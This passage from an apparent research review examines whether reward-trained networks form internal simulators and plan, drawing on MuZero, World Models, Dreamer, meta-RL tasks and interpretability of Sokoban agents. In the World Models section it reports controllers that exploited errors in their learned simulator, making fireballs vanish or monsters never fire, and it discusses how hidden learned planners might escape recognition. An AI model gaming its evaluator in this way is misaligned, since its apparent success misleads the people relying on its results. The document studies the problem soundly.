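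Predictions were almost perfect one or two steps ahead, but the errors grew steadily over five or ten steps, even for the agent's own behaviour, which had produced the training data. The researchers also tested every possible sequence of four actions, or eight in Cart Pole. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the worse the model predicted its reward. In Cart Pole and the landing game, models from early in training also gave inaccurate scores to the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits what planning can discover, because a deeper search won't find a good policy if the model scores it badly.

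He and colleagues tested this by replacing MuZero's learned policy, which normally suggests moves to the search, with one that gave every action equal probability. They also removed the learned value estimates, so that the search depended on the model alone. In Breakout and the landing game, this unguided search failed completely. In Cart Pole it had some success, but did far worse than the same search with the real dynamics. With the learned policy restored, planning improved the agent's play in Cart Pole and the landing game, though only modestly compared with what the real dynamics made possible. So besides suggesting moves, the policy keeps the search among actions whose outcomes the model can predict.

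In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) looked at what MuZero's hidden states contain. They added a decoder, a network that turns a hidden state back into a picture, and trained it together with MuZero on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. In the board games, the decoded pictures showed the stones correctly after several imagined moves but were blurred by about the twentieth. The pictures were worse for the three Atari games, and in Breakout the ball was missing even before any imagined moves.

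The decoder shaped the hidden states during training, so clear pictures don't prove that an ordinary MuZero network holds the same information. In Breakout, the pictures were mostly wrong unless the researchers weighted the decoder heavily in the loss, but changing that weight had no consistent effect on the score. This result may be more informative than the clear pictures, since a simulator can evidently be good enough to play with even when the decoder can't accurately reconstruct the game from it.

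Guei and colleagues also decoded a search tree from Gomoku. Because MuZero searches without the rules, the tree included a stone placed on an occupied point and moves played after the game was over. In one branch, White completed five in a row after Black had won, and the estimated value still favoured Black. Values stayed accurate for about ten imagined moves past the end of a game, so these impossible positions did little harm.

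Averaging helps explain how MuZero plays so well with such a model. In Go, some value estimates at successive imagined steps were too high and others too low, so the average over 15 or 30 steps was much more accurate than a single value. In Pong, the errors were mostly in the same direction, so averaging didn't reduce them, but they stayed small. Searches with thousands of simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku but harmed it in Breakout and Ms. Pacman.

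### Most of the benefit comes during training

MuZero can use its simulator to choose actions during training, to produce targets for the network to learn from, and to choose actions in the final test. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues switched these uses on and off in eight tasks, including 9×9 Go, Ms. Pacman, simulated robots and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. They scaled the scores so that an untrained policy scored 0 and the full system scored 100.

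| Where MuZero searched more than one step ahead | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7 |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7 |
| Producing learning targets | 68.5 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both, and choosing actions in the final test | 100 |

By the end of training, the policy had learned most of what search could add. In the final test, searching helped much only in Go and Acrobot, a task that involves swinging a two-jointed pendulum upright. Looking two steps ahead was enough to learn a reasonably strong policy even in Sokoban and Go, and search depth made little difference in most of the other tasks.

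These results suggest that learning from a simulator can help more than planning with it when acting. They are also a problem for Hubinger and colleagues' argument that search helps in situations unlike those in training. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a small version of Ms. Pacman and then tested them in new ones. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly, and beyond about 125 simulations it made the agents much worse. Even when the agents searched with the exact simulator, they performed well below agents that had trained on the new kind of maze.

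The learned policy and value estimates were part of the problem, because they had to guide the search in mazes they did not fit. In a separate test, the researchers used an exact simulator but had the search try all actions evenly. Performance collapsed because the value estimates were unreliable for moves that the policy rarely made. A network with a perfect simulator could therefore still plan badly if it could not evaluate the results accurately. However, each agent trained on a single task, and Hamrick and colleagues leave multi-task agents to future work.

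### Wrong models that the loss cannot reject

More training would not necessarily fix MuZero's errors, because its loss is sometimes lower for a wrong model than for the true one. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) gives two examples, using a simplified loss that scores only predicted rewards.

The first involves chance. In one example, a robot presses a button and a lamp turns red or green with equal probability. If the lamp is red, turning left earns 1 and turning right earns nothing. If it is green, the rewards are reversed. The recorded data come from a robot that turned at random. In a wrong model, the lamp always turns amber, and either turn earns 0.5.

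The loss replays the recorded turns without giving the model the colour that appeared. The true model samples red or green, and its reward prediction is off by 1 half the time, for an average squared error of 1/2. The amber model is always off by 0.5, for a squared error of 1/4, so it has the lower loss however much data there is. But the amber model values the policy of following the lamp at 0.5, when that policy actually earns 1. A planner using the amber model would choose any alternative with a guaranteed reward of 0.7 over the button.

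Jiang's other example is deterministic. A robot presses left or right twenty times, and only the last press affects its reward, which is 1 for left and 0 for right. A wrong model predicts the same rewards, except that it predicts 100 for pressing right all twenty times. A robot that presses at random will do that about once in a million attempts, and until then the wrong model predicts every reward as well as the correct one. A planner using the wrong model would press right all twenty times to get the predicted 100. There is no particular reason for training to produce this error, but if it did, the planner would find it, since it looks for the highest predicted reward.

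Models that have to predict the next state need far less data to rule out this second kind of mistake. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) show in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that the problem extends to a family of losses like MuZero's, and propose corrections. The failures are not universal. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) studies MuZero-style learning with provable guarantees in linear systems with random noise, where Jiang accepts that the loss may be justified.

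### An agent that cheated its own dream

In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside a simulator it had learned. The agent has three parts. A vision network compresses each game frame into a short code. A recurrent memory network predicts the next code from the current one and the agent's action. A very small controller picks the actions.

The task came from the shooting game Doom. Monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the agent has to dodge them for as long as it can, up to 2,100 time steps. Ha and Schmidhuber proceeded as follows:

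1. They recorded 10,000 games played at random.
2. They trained the vision network to compress and reconstruct the frames.
3. They trained the memory network to predict the next code and whether the agent was about to die.
4. They used an evolutionary algorithm to improve the controller, with the memory network standing in for the game.
5. They tested the controller in the real game.

The controller had 1,088 parameters, compared with about six million in the other two networks. It survived for around 1,100 steps in the real game, where an average of 750 counts as solving the task.

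Earlier controllers cheated in the simulator by moving so that the monsters never fired, or by making fireballs vanish as they formed. These tactics don't work in the real game. The controller could read the memory network's hidden state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's internal memory.

To address this, they made the simulator less predictable. The memory network outputs probabilities for the next code, and a setting called the temperature controls how randomly that code is chosen.

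| Temperature | Steps survived in the simulator | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A controller that moved at random survived for 210 steps in the real game, so the two that looked nearly perfect in the simulator had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.10, the agent needed no tricks to survive in the simulator, because the simulated monsters never fired whatever it did. Higher temperatures made the simulator more random, so tricks that depended on a precise error stopped working reliably. Too much randomness made the simulated game too hard to learn from.

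The researchers found the right temperature by testing controllers in the real game, and they could see how the controller cheated because the vision network could turn the imagined codes back into pictures. A developer who didn't know that a network contained a simulator would have no temperature setting to adjust and no pictures to inspect. The planning part of such a network might also have the same access to the simulator's internal state that made cheating easy here.

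A second experiment, with a racing car, shows that a world model can help without being used as a simulator. The controller trained on the real track. It received the memory network's hidden state as an extra input but never ran the model forward to compare possible futures. With this input, its average score rose from 632 to 906, and its driving became much steadier.

### Dreamer

Ha and Schmidhuber trained their networks one at a time and collected the data once. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how Dreamer, a series of agents that began in 2019, trains vision and memory together as a single world model. The agent replays real experience to improve the world model, then starts imagined runs from the states it has encoded. An actor chooses the imagined actions, a critic estimates their value, and both learn from the results. Dreamer computes its policy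 from simulated experience alone, which He and colleagues contrast with Dyna's mix of real and simulated experience.

*Latent Imagination for Parameterized Action Spaces* (2026) describes an agent, built on the third version, that imagines only during training. Its tasks require it to choose both a kind of action, such as a kick, and the action's settings, such as the force. During training, the agent tries every kind of action from each imagined state and compares the values. When it acts for real, it makes a single pass through its network. Testing the finished agent for look-ahead would find none, although it learned its behaviour in a simulator.

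Dreamer is normally trained to reconstruct the images it sees, so its designers specify more of what it represents than MuZero's designers did. Reconstruction seems to help. According to Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026), earlier versions without it consistently did worse on difficult benchmarks, and the lab's own variant, Dreamer-CDP, is meant to do better. Reconstruction also has drawbacks. Ha and Schmidhuber's vision network reproduced the brick pattern on the walls in Doom in detail, but in the racing game it missed details of the road that mattered for driving.

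*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presented Dreamer 4, the latest numbered version. It learned from 2,500 hours of video of people playing Minecraft, with a record of their keyboard and mouse actions. It first learned to compress and predict the video, then to imitate the players and predict rewards. Finally, it improved its policy by reinforcement learning inside its learned simulator. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to learn from recorded data alone how to obtain diamonds in Minecraft, which takes a long chain of steps.

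Dreamer 4's simulator is much broader than the one in Doom. People playing inside it could complete 14 of 16 test tasks, such as placing blocks and riding boats, according to a summary of the Dreamer 4 paper. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview since updated to cover later work, attributes this accuracy to an expressive model and large, varied data, and notes that the simulator runs more slowly than earlier ones. Dreamer 4 adds the policy and the reward predictor to the network that simulates the game. A single network can therefore hold both a simulator and a policy that learned from it, although the code still determines when the imagined runs begin and what the network learns from them.

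### The engineering behind each system

| System | What people designed | What kept simulator errors in check |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Three linked functions, training on five-step unrolls, tree search, targets taken from the search | A learned policy that steers the search towards familiar actions; a steady supply of new games |
| *World Models* | Separate vision, memory and control networks, a predictor of death, an evolutionary algorithm | Added randomness; tests in the real game |
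| Dreamer, third version | A joint world model, replay of real experience, an actor and a critic that train on imagined runs | New real experience as the policy changes |
| Dreamer 4 | A video compressor, a large prediction network, a learned reward, three training phases | Broad human data; a training objective that stops errors from building up; a policy that starts from imitation and stays close to it |

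All of these systems needed some protection against errors in their own simulators. MuZero and Dreamer 4 both keep imagined behaviour close to behaviour that the simulator has data about. A network with an accidental simulator might get some of this protection without being designed to have it, if the network's habits guided which actions it imagined. It would lose that protection if its planning process learned to consider actions far from those habits.

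### From designed simulators to accidental ones

MuZero has a component trained only to predict the consequences of actions, with a loss that checks its predictions at each of five steps. Those predictions still go wrong when the agent considers something unusual. An ordinary network has no such loss, so a simulator it learned by accident would probably be less accurate and predict less far ahead.

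This is a reasonable guess about a simulator's quality, but it is less informative about whether one would form. Like an inefficient planner, a narrow simulator can survive training as long as it helps. Two steps of look-ahead were enough for much of MuZero's learning, and its values were useful even in impossible positions. Some of the narrowness also comes from the data. The agents that He and colleagues studied each played one game in an increasingly fixed way, while Dreamer 4 learned a much broader simulator from thousands of hours of varied play. Training on many tasks might likewise push a network towards a broader model.

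MuZero learned to plan without being told what a stone or a ball was, which is good evidence that rewards, values and policies can be enough to fill a simulator with useful content. But its designers supplied the simulator's structure by making g take an action as input, feeding its output back into it, and training it on what happened several steps later. An ordinary network has to discover that running a prediction forward is worthwhile before this kind of training pressure can improve the prediction. MuZero provides almost no evidence about how often that happens.

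It does suggest that an accidental simulator could be hard to recognise. If training rewards only good choices, the simulator may merge situations that people would treat as different, as the robot's model merged the hall and the bedroom. A probe for the ball's position could then find nothing, even in a network that plans several steps ahead. Researchers would have a better chance of recognising the simulator if they looked for information the agent needs to choose well, then changed that information to see whether the agent's choices changed too.

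## Training experiments in which no world model was asked for

MuZero's designers trained its dynamics function to predict rewards, values and policies. Freeman, Metz and Ha removed that kind of training signal in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*. Their agent has a component that takes an observation and an action and computes the next observation. Training never compares this output with the real next observation, and adjusts the component only to increase the agent's reward.

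Experiments like this one test fairly directly whether an internal simulator can arise by accident. But most of them use behaviour as evidence, and a simpler mechanism can often produce the same behaviour.

### An agent that sees one frame in ten

The method is called observational dropout. At each time step, the agent sees the real observation with probability p. Otherwise it sees the component's guess, which depends on the agent's last action and the previous observation, real or guessed. The policy gets no signal showing which kind it received. If p is 10 per cent, there are on average nine guesses between real observations, and the component makes each guess after the first from the one before.

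In the main test, the agent had to move a cart to swing up a pole hanging from it, then keep the pole balanced. Reward can shape the component because a bad guess about the pole's angle leads the agent to push the cart in the wrong direction. The agent still solved the task when it saw only a tenth of the frames, and solved it about half the time when it saw a twentieth.

The researchers tested what the component had learned by training a new policy entirely inside it and then trying that policy on the real cart. Some of the models that formed when the agent saw 3 to 5 per cent of the frames were good enough for a policy trained inside them to swing the real pole up and balance it briefly. These models were still inaccurate, and inside one of them the best policy balanced the pole at a slant. When the agent saw most of the frames, it didn't need the component, and no usable model formed.

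In this test, the component did better than a network of the same size trained to predict observations. The advantage disappeared when the researchers made that network ten times as wide. Similarly, Grimm and colleagues found that models fitted to values were most useful when they had little capacity.

But a model can be useful for training a policy without being accurate. The researchers showed that a controller designed for randomly chosen dynamics will often work on the real pole when the task is only to balance it from an upright start. Swinging the pole up is a stricter test because it takes two different skills, adding energy and then removing it.

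The grid world in the same paper shows how much the component's design mattered. The agent collects apples and avoids fires. When it moves right, the ideal prediction shifts everything in view one square to the left. A typical component with a convolutional design, which applies the same small rule all over the grid, learned the correct shift for moves down and to the right but not for the other directions. A fully connected component had almost nine times as many parameters and no such rule built in. The researchers couldn't interpret its predictions, but its agents scored nearly as well.

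The code forced much of the outcome. It fixed the component's inputs and outputs, fed its guesses back into it, and replaced them with the real observation whenever one arrived. The researchers also usually kept the policy small, so that it couldn't learn to rely on guesses that only it could interpret. The results with the fully connected component suggest that, under looser constraints, training on reward still produces something useful, but people may not be able to recognise it as a prediction.

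The agent therefore has a partial world model and runs it forward. But the simulation keeps pace with the real world and follows only the actions the agent takes, much as someone crossing a dark room keeps guessing where they are. A network could do much the same by remembering recent positions and speeds. The experiment doesn't show the agent comparing alternative futures, so it isn't evidence of planning. The researchers, not the agent, arranged for a policy to learn from the simulated experience.

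### Learning with frozen weights

In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained recurrent networks on families of related tasks. In one family, each episode gave the network a hundred pulls on a new two-armed slot machine with unknown chances of paying out. The network received its last action and last reward as inputs, and the researchers reset its memory between episodes. A model-free algorithm adjusted its weights over 20,000 episodes.

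The researchers then froze the weights and gave the network new machines. It tried both arms and settled on the better one. It lost less reward than two standard algorithms designed for this problem, but more than the best possible strategy. A network trained without the last reward as an input did no better than chance.

The network is learning within a run, because its fiftieth pull depends on the results of the first forty-nine, which it can only be carrying in its activity. Its learning algorithm also differs from the one that set its weights. In a later experiment with payouts that changed over time, the network learned faster when the payouts changed more often, and its learning rate was orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 programmed into the outer algorithm. Byrnes's objection about slow outer loops is weak when episodes are this short.

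Training does not always produce such an algorithm. In one task, the network had to choose repeatedly between two unfamiliar pictures, one of which always earned a reward. A network that has learned how the task works needs to see only one outcome to choose correctly from then on. Of 50 networks that differed only in their random starting points, 14 reached the best possible performance. All the networks also had to learn to process images and steer their gaze, so the failures were not all due to difficulty in learning to learn.

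The network can improve by keeping a running estimate of how much reward each arm has given and updating it only from real pulls, so none of this requires it to simulate pulls.

### A reward after a rare transition

Neuroscientists use the two-step task to distinguish planning from habit in people and animals. *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2018) gave the task to a network. In effect, the task has two levers and two rooms. Lever 1 leads to room A 80 per cent of the time and to room B 20 per cent of the time, and lever 2 does the reverse. One room gives a reward 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. Before each trial there is a 2.5 per cent chance that the rooms swap reward probabilities, but the levers' probabilities never change.

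Suppose an agent pulls lever 1, ends up in the less likely room, B, and gets a reward. A model-free learner becomes more likely to pull lever 1 again, because that action came before the reward. A model-based learner treats the reward as evidence that room B is probably the rich one and pulls lever 2, which usually leads there. The second response is better because, if B is rich, lever 2 leads to a reward 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74 per cent, of the time, and lever 1 only 26 per cent.

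| What happened on the last trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Repeats the lever | Repeats the lever |
| Rare transition, reward | Repeats the lever | Switches |
| Common transition, no reward | Switches | Switches |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switches | Repeats the lever |

The researchers trained the network with a model-free algorithm for 10,000 episodes of 100 trials, froze its weights and tested it on 300 more. Its choices followed the model-based pattern. Its reward prediction errors, the differences between the reward it expected and the reward it got, also closely matched those of a planning algorithm.

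The task rewarded this behaviour. According to *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016), planning brings no real gain in accuracy in the original version, where the common transitions have a probability of 0.7, so training on reward alone would have done little to favour planning there. Wang and colleagues used versions in which knowing how the levers work matters more.

### Planning, or a good rule about rooms

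The network could produce the model-based pattern without looking ahead. Suppose it stores one number, its confidence that room B is currently the rich one, and always pulls lever 2 when that number is high and lever 1 when it is low. A reward in room B raises the number from 50 to 90 per cent, whichever lever led there, so the network pulls lever 2 next. If it reaches room B again and gets nothing, the number falls to about 45 per cent, allowing for the chance of a swap, and the network switches to lever 1.

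This habit produces correct responses to rare transitions without predicting where a lever leads. Because the levers worked the same way throughout training, the weights can store the link between "B is rich" and "pull lever 2" directly.

*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) showed that model-free strategies can look model-based in some versions of the task. Wang and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that their result had other interpretations. In 2018 they argued against one habit-like explanation, using a more detailed analysis that covered the five previous trials. But the planning algorithm they compared with the network also kept track of which room was rich, so a close match between the two does not show that the network looked ahead.

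Li and Mattar (2022) tested the alternatives more directly in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?* They trained recurrent networks on the task and fitted several families of algorithms to the networks' choices. Planning and hidden-state tracking both fitted well overall, but only tracking correctly predicted how the probabilities changed from trial to trial. The networks' internal activity also moved closer to the tracking solution during training. The simple habit is therefore the better explanation, at least for networks like theirs.

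*Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* (2024) reproduces the same pattern of choices with a different network model that has two parts. One infers the hidden state by learning to predict observations, and the other learns from reward which action suits each state. The model doesn't need to simulate a trial before choosing.

The task is stricter if the levers change too. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021) describes a version in which the common and rare transitions occasionally swap, so that a fixed link between a rich room and a lever stops working. This version is a much better test of planning in animals, but a network trained on thousands of such swaps could still succeed by habit. It would only need to learn the right lever for each of the four combinations of rich room and lever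 arrangement.

The two-step experiments are therefore good evidence that ordinary training can produce a learner inside a network, but weak evidence of planning and no evidence of learning from imagined trials. The network must have learned how the levers work, but perhaps only as a habit, not as a model it could use for anything else.

### Copying an expert

In the dispute with Turner over AlphaZero, Gwern described learning algorithms as layers in which simple ones produce more sophisticated ones. On this view, evolution is a slow model-free process that produced animals with simple habit learning, from which model-based learning then developed. Gwern's example from AI is *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand and colleagues, 2023), in which a model-free outer algorithm produced an inner ability to learn by imitation.

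The agent in that experiment enters an unfamiliar landscape and earns reward by visiting coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know. An expert that knows the order is present for part of the time. The trained agent follows the expert, remembers the route and continues alone after the expert leaves. Its weights stay fixed throughout. Gwern credits the result to memory, varied environments and simple built-in biases, including an extra training objective that made the network keep track of the other player's position.

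This extends learned learning from rewards to demonstrations, and it supports Gwern's claim that one kind of learning can give rise to another. It is much weaker evidence for an inner simulator, because the expert supplies the experience and the agent can succeed by storing a route and following it, without imagining one it hasn't been shown.

### Maps in the memory of navigating agents

A representation of the world is more useful to a network in navigation, because the agent can't see most of the places it may need to reach. The agents in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) couldn't see at all. They sensed only their own movement and the direction and distance of a target, but they reached the target about 95 per cent of the time in houses they had never been in.

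The agents followed walls and remembered where they had been. When the researchers passed one agent's memory to a second agent, the second took shortcuts that the first had not taken. The researchers could also reconstruct a rough map of the open space from the memory. Nobody had trained the agents to draw a map, so this is good evidence for a world model, at least of where an agent can and cannot walk. The experiment doesn't show that the agents tried out routes on the map. An agent could take a shortcut by heading for the target and using its memory only to avoid known obstacles.

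Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) make a bolder claim about planning in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*. Their environment, ForageWorld, is a grid of 96 by 96 squares, and the agent sees a 9 by 11 area of it. The agent has to find water and food, sleep, and avoid predators. Its food is cows, which gather in patches that run low once the agent has eaten there. Each episode takes place in a new arena. The reward depends on the agent keeping its health, food, water and energy above half.

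The trained agents began an episode with widening loops around their starting point, much like those ants and bees make in unfamiliar surroundings. Later they travelled directly between places where they had found food. They preferred patches they had visited recently and where they had seen more cows, and avoided patches where they had met more predators. Agents without memory did much worse.

The researchers then trained a linear decoder to read the agent's position from the network's memory. The decoder could estimate the agent's past and future positions better than chance, up to 50 to 100 steps away. The researchers interpret this as a sign of planning in a network that has no explicit world model.

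In the main experiments, the researchers gave the network a second training objective, reporting its current position relative to the start. When they removed this objective and trained on reward alone, the decoder did no better than chance at recovering a map from the network, and the agent performed worse in large arenas. The blind agents had less need for such an objective because their sensors already measured how far they had moved.

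The decoder's ability to recover future positions also has a simpler explanation than planning. The agent moves at most one square per step, can't leave the arena and often returns to where it started. Its current position is therefore a good guide to where it will be fifty steps later, even if it has no planned destination. If the decoder relied mainly on current position, that would explain why it failed once the network no longer had to represent that position.

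In a later article about the work, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) accept that planning is very hard to recognise from behaviour alone. An agent walking towards food might have planned its route, or it might decide at each step from memory or follow a simple rule. They regard the decoding as the stronger evidence. A more convincing test would be to change the future position encoded in the network and see whether the agent goes somewhere else, as researchers have done with the plans of agents that play Sokoban. The ForageWorld results so far show that agents remember a changing world and use that memory sensibly, but they don't establish whether the agents plan.

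### A network that learned when to imagine

None of these networks clearly learned from imagined experience. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes how researchers extended the networks of Wang and colleagues to do so. Like Dyna, the extended network updates its policy using imagined experience from a learned model, but the updates change the network's activity, not its weights.

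In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) put such an agent in a small maze with a hidden goal. The agent had 20 seconds to reach the goal as many times as possible. Each time it did, it restarted from a random square and had to find its way back. At each step it could move in one of four directions or think. Thinking meant imagining up to eight moves, which it drew from its own policy and ran through its world model. The network then received as input the imagined moves and a prediction of whether they had reached the goal.

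A real move took 400 milliseconds and a round of thinking took 120, so an agent that thought too much would collect less reward. The researchers didn't tell the agent when to think or what to do with the results. After eight million training episodes, it chose to think roughly 30 per cent of the time, mostly when it was far from the goal or had just arrived on a new square. People playing the same game also paused longest in these situations, although the correlation between their thinking time and the agent's tendency to think was weak, at 0.19.

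Several tests showed that the agent used what it imagined:

- When the researchers made it think more before setting off, it took fewer moves to reach the goal, with improvements up to at least 15 rounds. The effect was much weaker if they withheld the results of the imagined moves from the network, so extra computing time explains little of it.
- An imagined path that reached the goal made the agent more likely to take the first step of that path. A path that failed made it less likely to.
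- The agent earned less when the researchers prevented it from thinking, or let it think equally often but at random moments.

This agent has a world model, plans with it and learns from simulated experience. The learning lasts only until the end of each episode, when the researchers reset the network's memory. But the agent does more than remember a plan, because it also learns from imagined failures.

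But this simulator didn't arise by accident. People wrote the option to think and the procedure for imagining moves, and they trained the world model with explicit losses for predicting the next square and the goal. Through training, the system learned when imagining was worth the time and how to use the results to choose better moves. An AlphaZero-like system that arose by accident would also have to learn these two things, so it matters that reward was enough to teach them. The experiment doesn't show whether training would also have produced the procedure for imagining moves if people hadn't written it.

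### Replay in the hippocampus

The brain is the natural comparison, since nobody programmed it. The hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, contains cells that fire when an animal is in a particular place. *Optimism and pessimism in optimised replay* (2022) describes how these cells also fire in orderly sequences while a rodent rests. Some sequences trace paths it took recently, and others trace paths it might take next.

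Jensen and colleagues compared their agent's imagined paths with recordings from rats in a changing maze. The rats had to keep returning to a home location between visits to unpredictable places. The rats' replayed paths avoided the maze's current walls and passed through the home location more often than expected by chance. When a replay reached home without crossing a wall, the rat's next move was more likely to match the replay's first step. This effect did not appear on trips to places the rat had not yet discovered.

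The match could arise without the replay influencing the rat, since a rat that has already decided to go left may replay the path it intends to take. To address this, the researchers looked at several replays in a row while the rat stood still. Later replays were more likely to reach home than the first, as expected if each replay improves the next. But the evidence was clearer for the third replay than for the second, and a rat may also be more likely to stop replaying once it has found a good path. The recordings are consistent with learning from imagined paths, but they do not prove it.

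Some replay may instead help to preserve memories. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that people replayed possible future paths before a choice, and did so more when planning was more useful. After learning the result, they replayed paths that they had visited less in the recent past.

Replay shows that a process without a programmer can produce something close to an internal simulator, but it doesn't show how much of the machinery an animal learns during its life and how much evolution supplies. Replay may be a part of planning that was useful before animals could plan. If it first helped them preserve memories, planning could have developed from it later.

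## Inside trained game players: the Sokoban and chess networks

Recordings from a rat's brain show what the animal replays, but researchers can't easily change a replay and see what the rat does next. In an artificial network, they can read and change any of the numbers it computes with. Several groups have done this with networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban and with one that plays chess. These experiments test for planning much more directly than observing behaviour does.

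### A puzzle with no way back

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. Stepping into a box's square pushes the box one square further, unless a wall or another box blocks it. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there. One careless push can make a level unsolvable long before this becomes obvious.

Guez and colleagues trained a network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) on 900,000 levels with four boxes each. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM with a grid-shaped memory. It keeps 32 numbers for each square of the board and updates them with the same small rule everywhere, which depends mainly on the square and its immediate neighbours. The main version has three such layers and runs all three three times before every move, for nine updates in a row. The memory carries over from one move to the next.

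The network learned only from rewards: it received 10 for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and a small penalty for each step. The training algorithm is a standard model-free one, with no world model or planner in the code.

After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved more new levels than any of the networks it was compared with, including three designed for planning.

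| Network | Structure | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | Grid-shaped memory, nine updates per move | 99% |
| ResNet | Deep image network, no memory | 96% |
| CNN | Plain image network, no memory | 92% |
| I2A | Forward simulation in a learned model | 84% |
| Flat LSTM | Three layers run three times, no grid | 74% |
| ATreeC | Shaped like a search tree | 57% |
| VIN | Shaped like dynamic programming | 56% |

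A high score is weak evidence of planning, since a plain image network also solved more than nine levels in ten. The effect of extra time is more informative, because a collection of fixed rules of thumb would gain little from it. Guez and colleagues made the trained DRC stand still for up to ten steps at the start of harder levels, so it could keep computing without new information. It then solved about 5 per cent more of them. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports the gain in solve rate as 4.7 per cent.

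The network also learned to give itself more time to compute. An earlier paper from the same group, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), found that it often paces in cycles at the start of a level, and that training encourages this. The maze agent of Jensen and colleagues could choose when to think because it was given an action for thinking. The Sokoban network has no such action, so it gains time by walking in circles, which can be worth the small penalty.

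### A map of arrows

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues first guessed what a Sokoban planner would need to keep track of. They chose two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. For many squares the answer is "never". The answers depend on what the agent does in the rest of the level, so the researchers could fill them in only after the agent had finished playing.

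They trained their own DRC and used probes to look for these facts. Each probe's input was only the 32 numbers that one layer held for one square. Accuracy is given as an F1 score, which is 1 for a probe that finds every case with no false positives. For box pushes, probes on the second layer scored between 0.91 and 0.93 in each of the four directions. Probes given the contents of the board square instead of the network's activity scored zero for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. Adding the neighbouring squares raised this only to about 0.4. The information therefore passes Li and colleagues' test for a learned representation, because an equally simple probe can't extract it from the input.

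The researchers also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of moves, such as "left, left, up, right". Probes that predicted the action a given number of steps ahead did only slightly better than probes that read the board. The network seems to store its plan as a map of arrows rather than a list of moves.

Across a whole board, the arrows usually form paths from boxes to targets. Over successive rounds of computation, these paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often for several boxes at once. Some plans changed before the agent acted on them. In one level, the network replaced a short route for a box, which was blocked, with a longer one. In another, it changed which target each box would go to. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, the map became steadily better at predicting what it later did.

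### Writing a new plan into the network

Arrows that predict behaviour could still be a by-product of the process that selects the agent's moves. To test this, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one, either for the agent itself or for a box. The trained agent normally chooses the short route.

Each answer a probe can give, such as "down" or "never", corresponds to a direction in the network's activity. The researchers added the direction for "never" to the activity at the squares on the short route, and the direction for the right arrow at the first square of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure using probes with random weights.

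| Layer changed | Agent's route | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random probes also sometimes sent the agent the long way, though their results varied widely, so disrupting the short route can be enough to redirect it. The researchers also had to renew the "never" marks at every step, and success fell when they left the marks out, especially for the agent's own route. But they drew only one arrow on the long route, and in the examples they show, the network filled in the rest of the path itself, which random disruption wouldn't explain.

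In another set of levels, a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the nearer box onto its target earns a point at once but blocks the corridor for good. Without thinking time, the agent made this mistake in all 200 levels. With a few steps of thinking time, it solved the great majority. The researchers could get the same effect without thinking time by drawing the right arrow in the agent's memory, which is good evidence that the agent uses the time to work out a plan.

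The plan representations and the benefit from thinking time also appeared together, early in training. Bush and colleagues conclude that the DRC plans.

### Where the arrows are, and how they spread

A probe can find a plan without revealing how the network made it. Taufeeque and colleagues worked out much of how a DRC makes its plans by studying the weights of one trained for two billion steps. Its three layers hold 96 numbers for each square. A channel is the grid of values that one of those numbers takes across the board.

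The researchers could read the plan without a probe in 59 of the 96 channels, which they call path channels. A strong value on a square in one of these channels means that a box or the agent will move from that square in the channel's direction. The other 37 channels mostly hold the positions of objects, the next action, or nothing the researchers could interpret.

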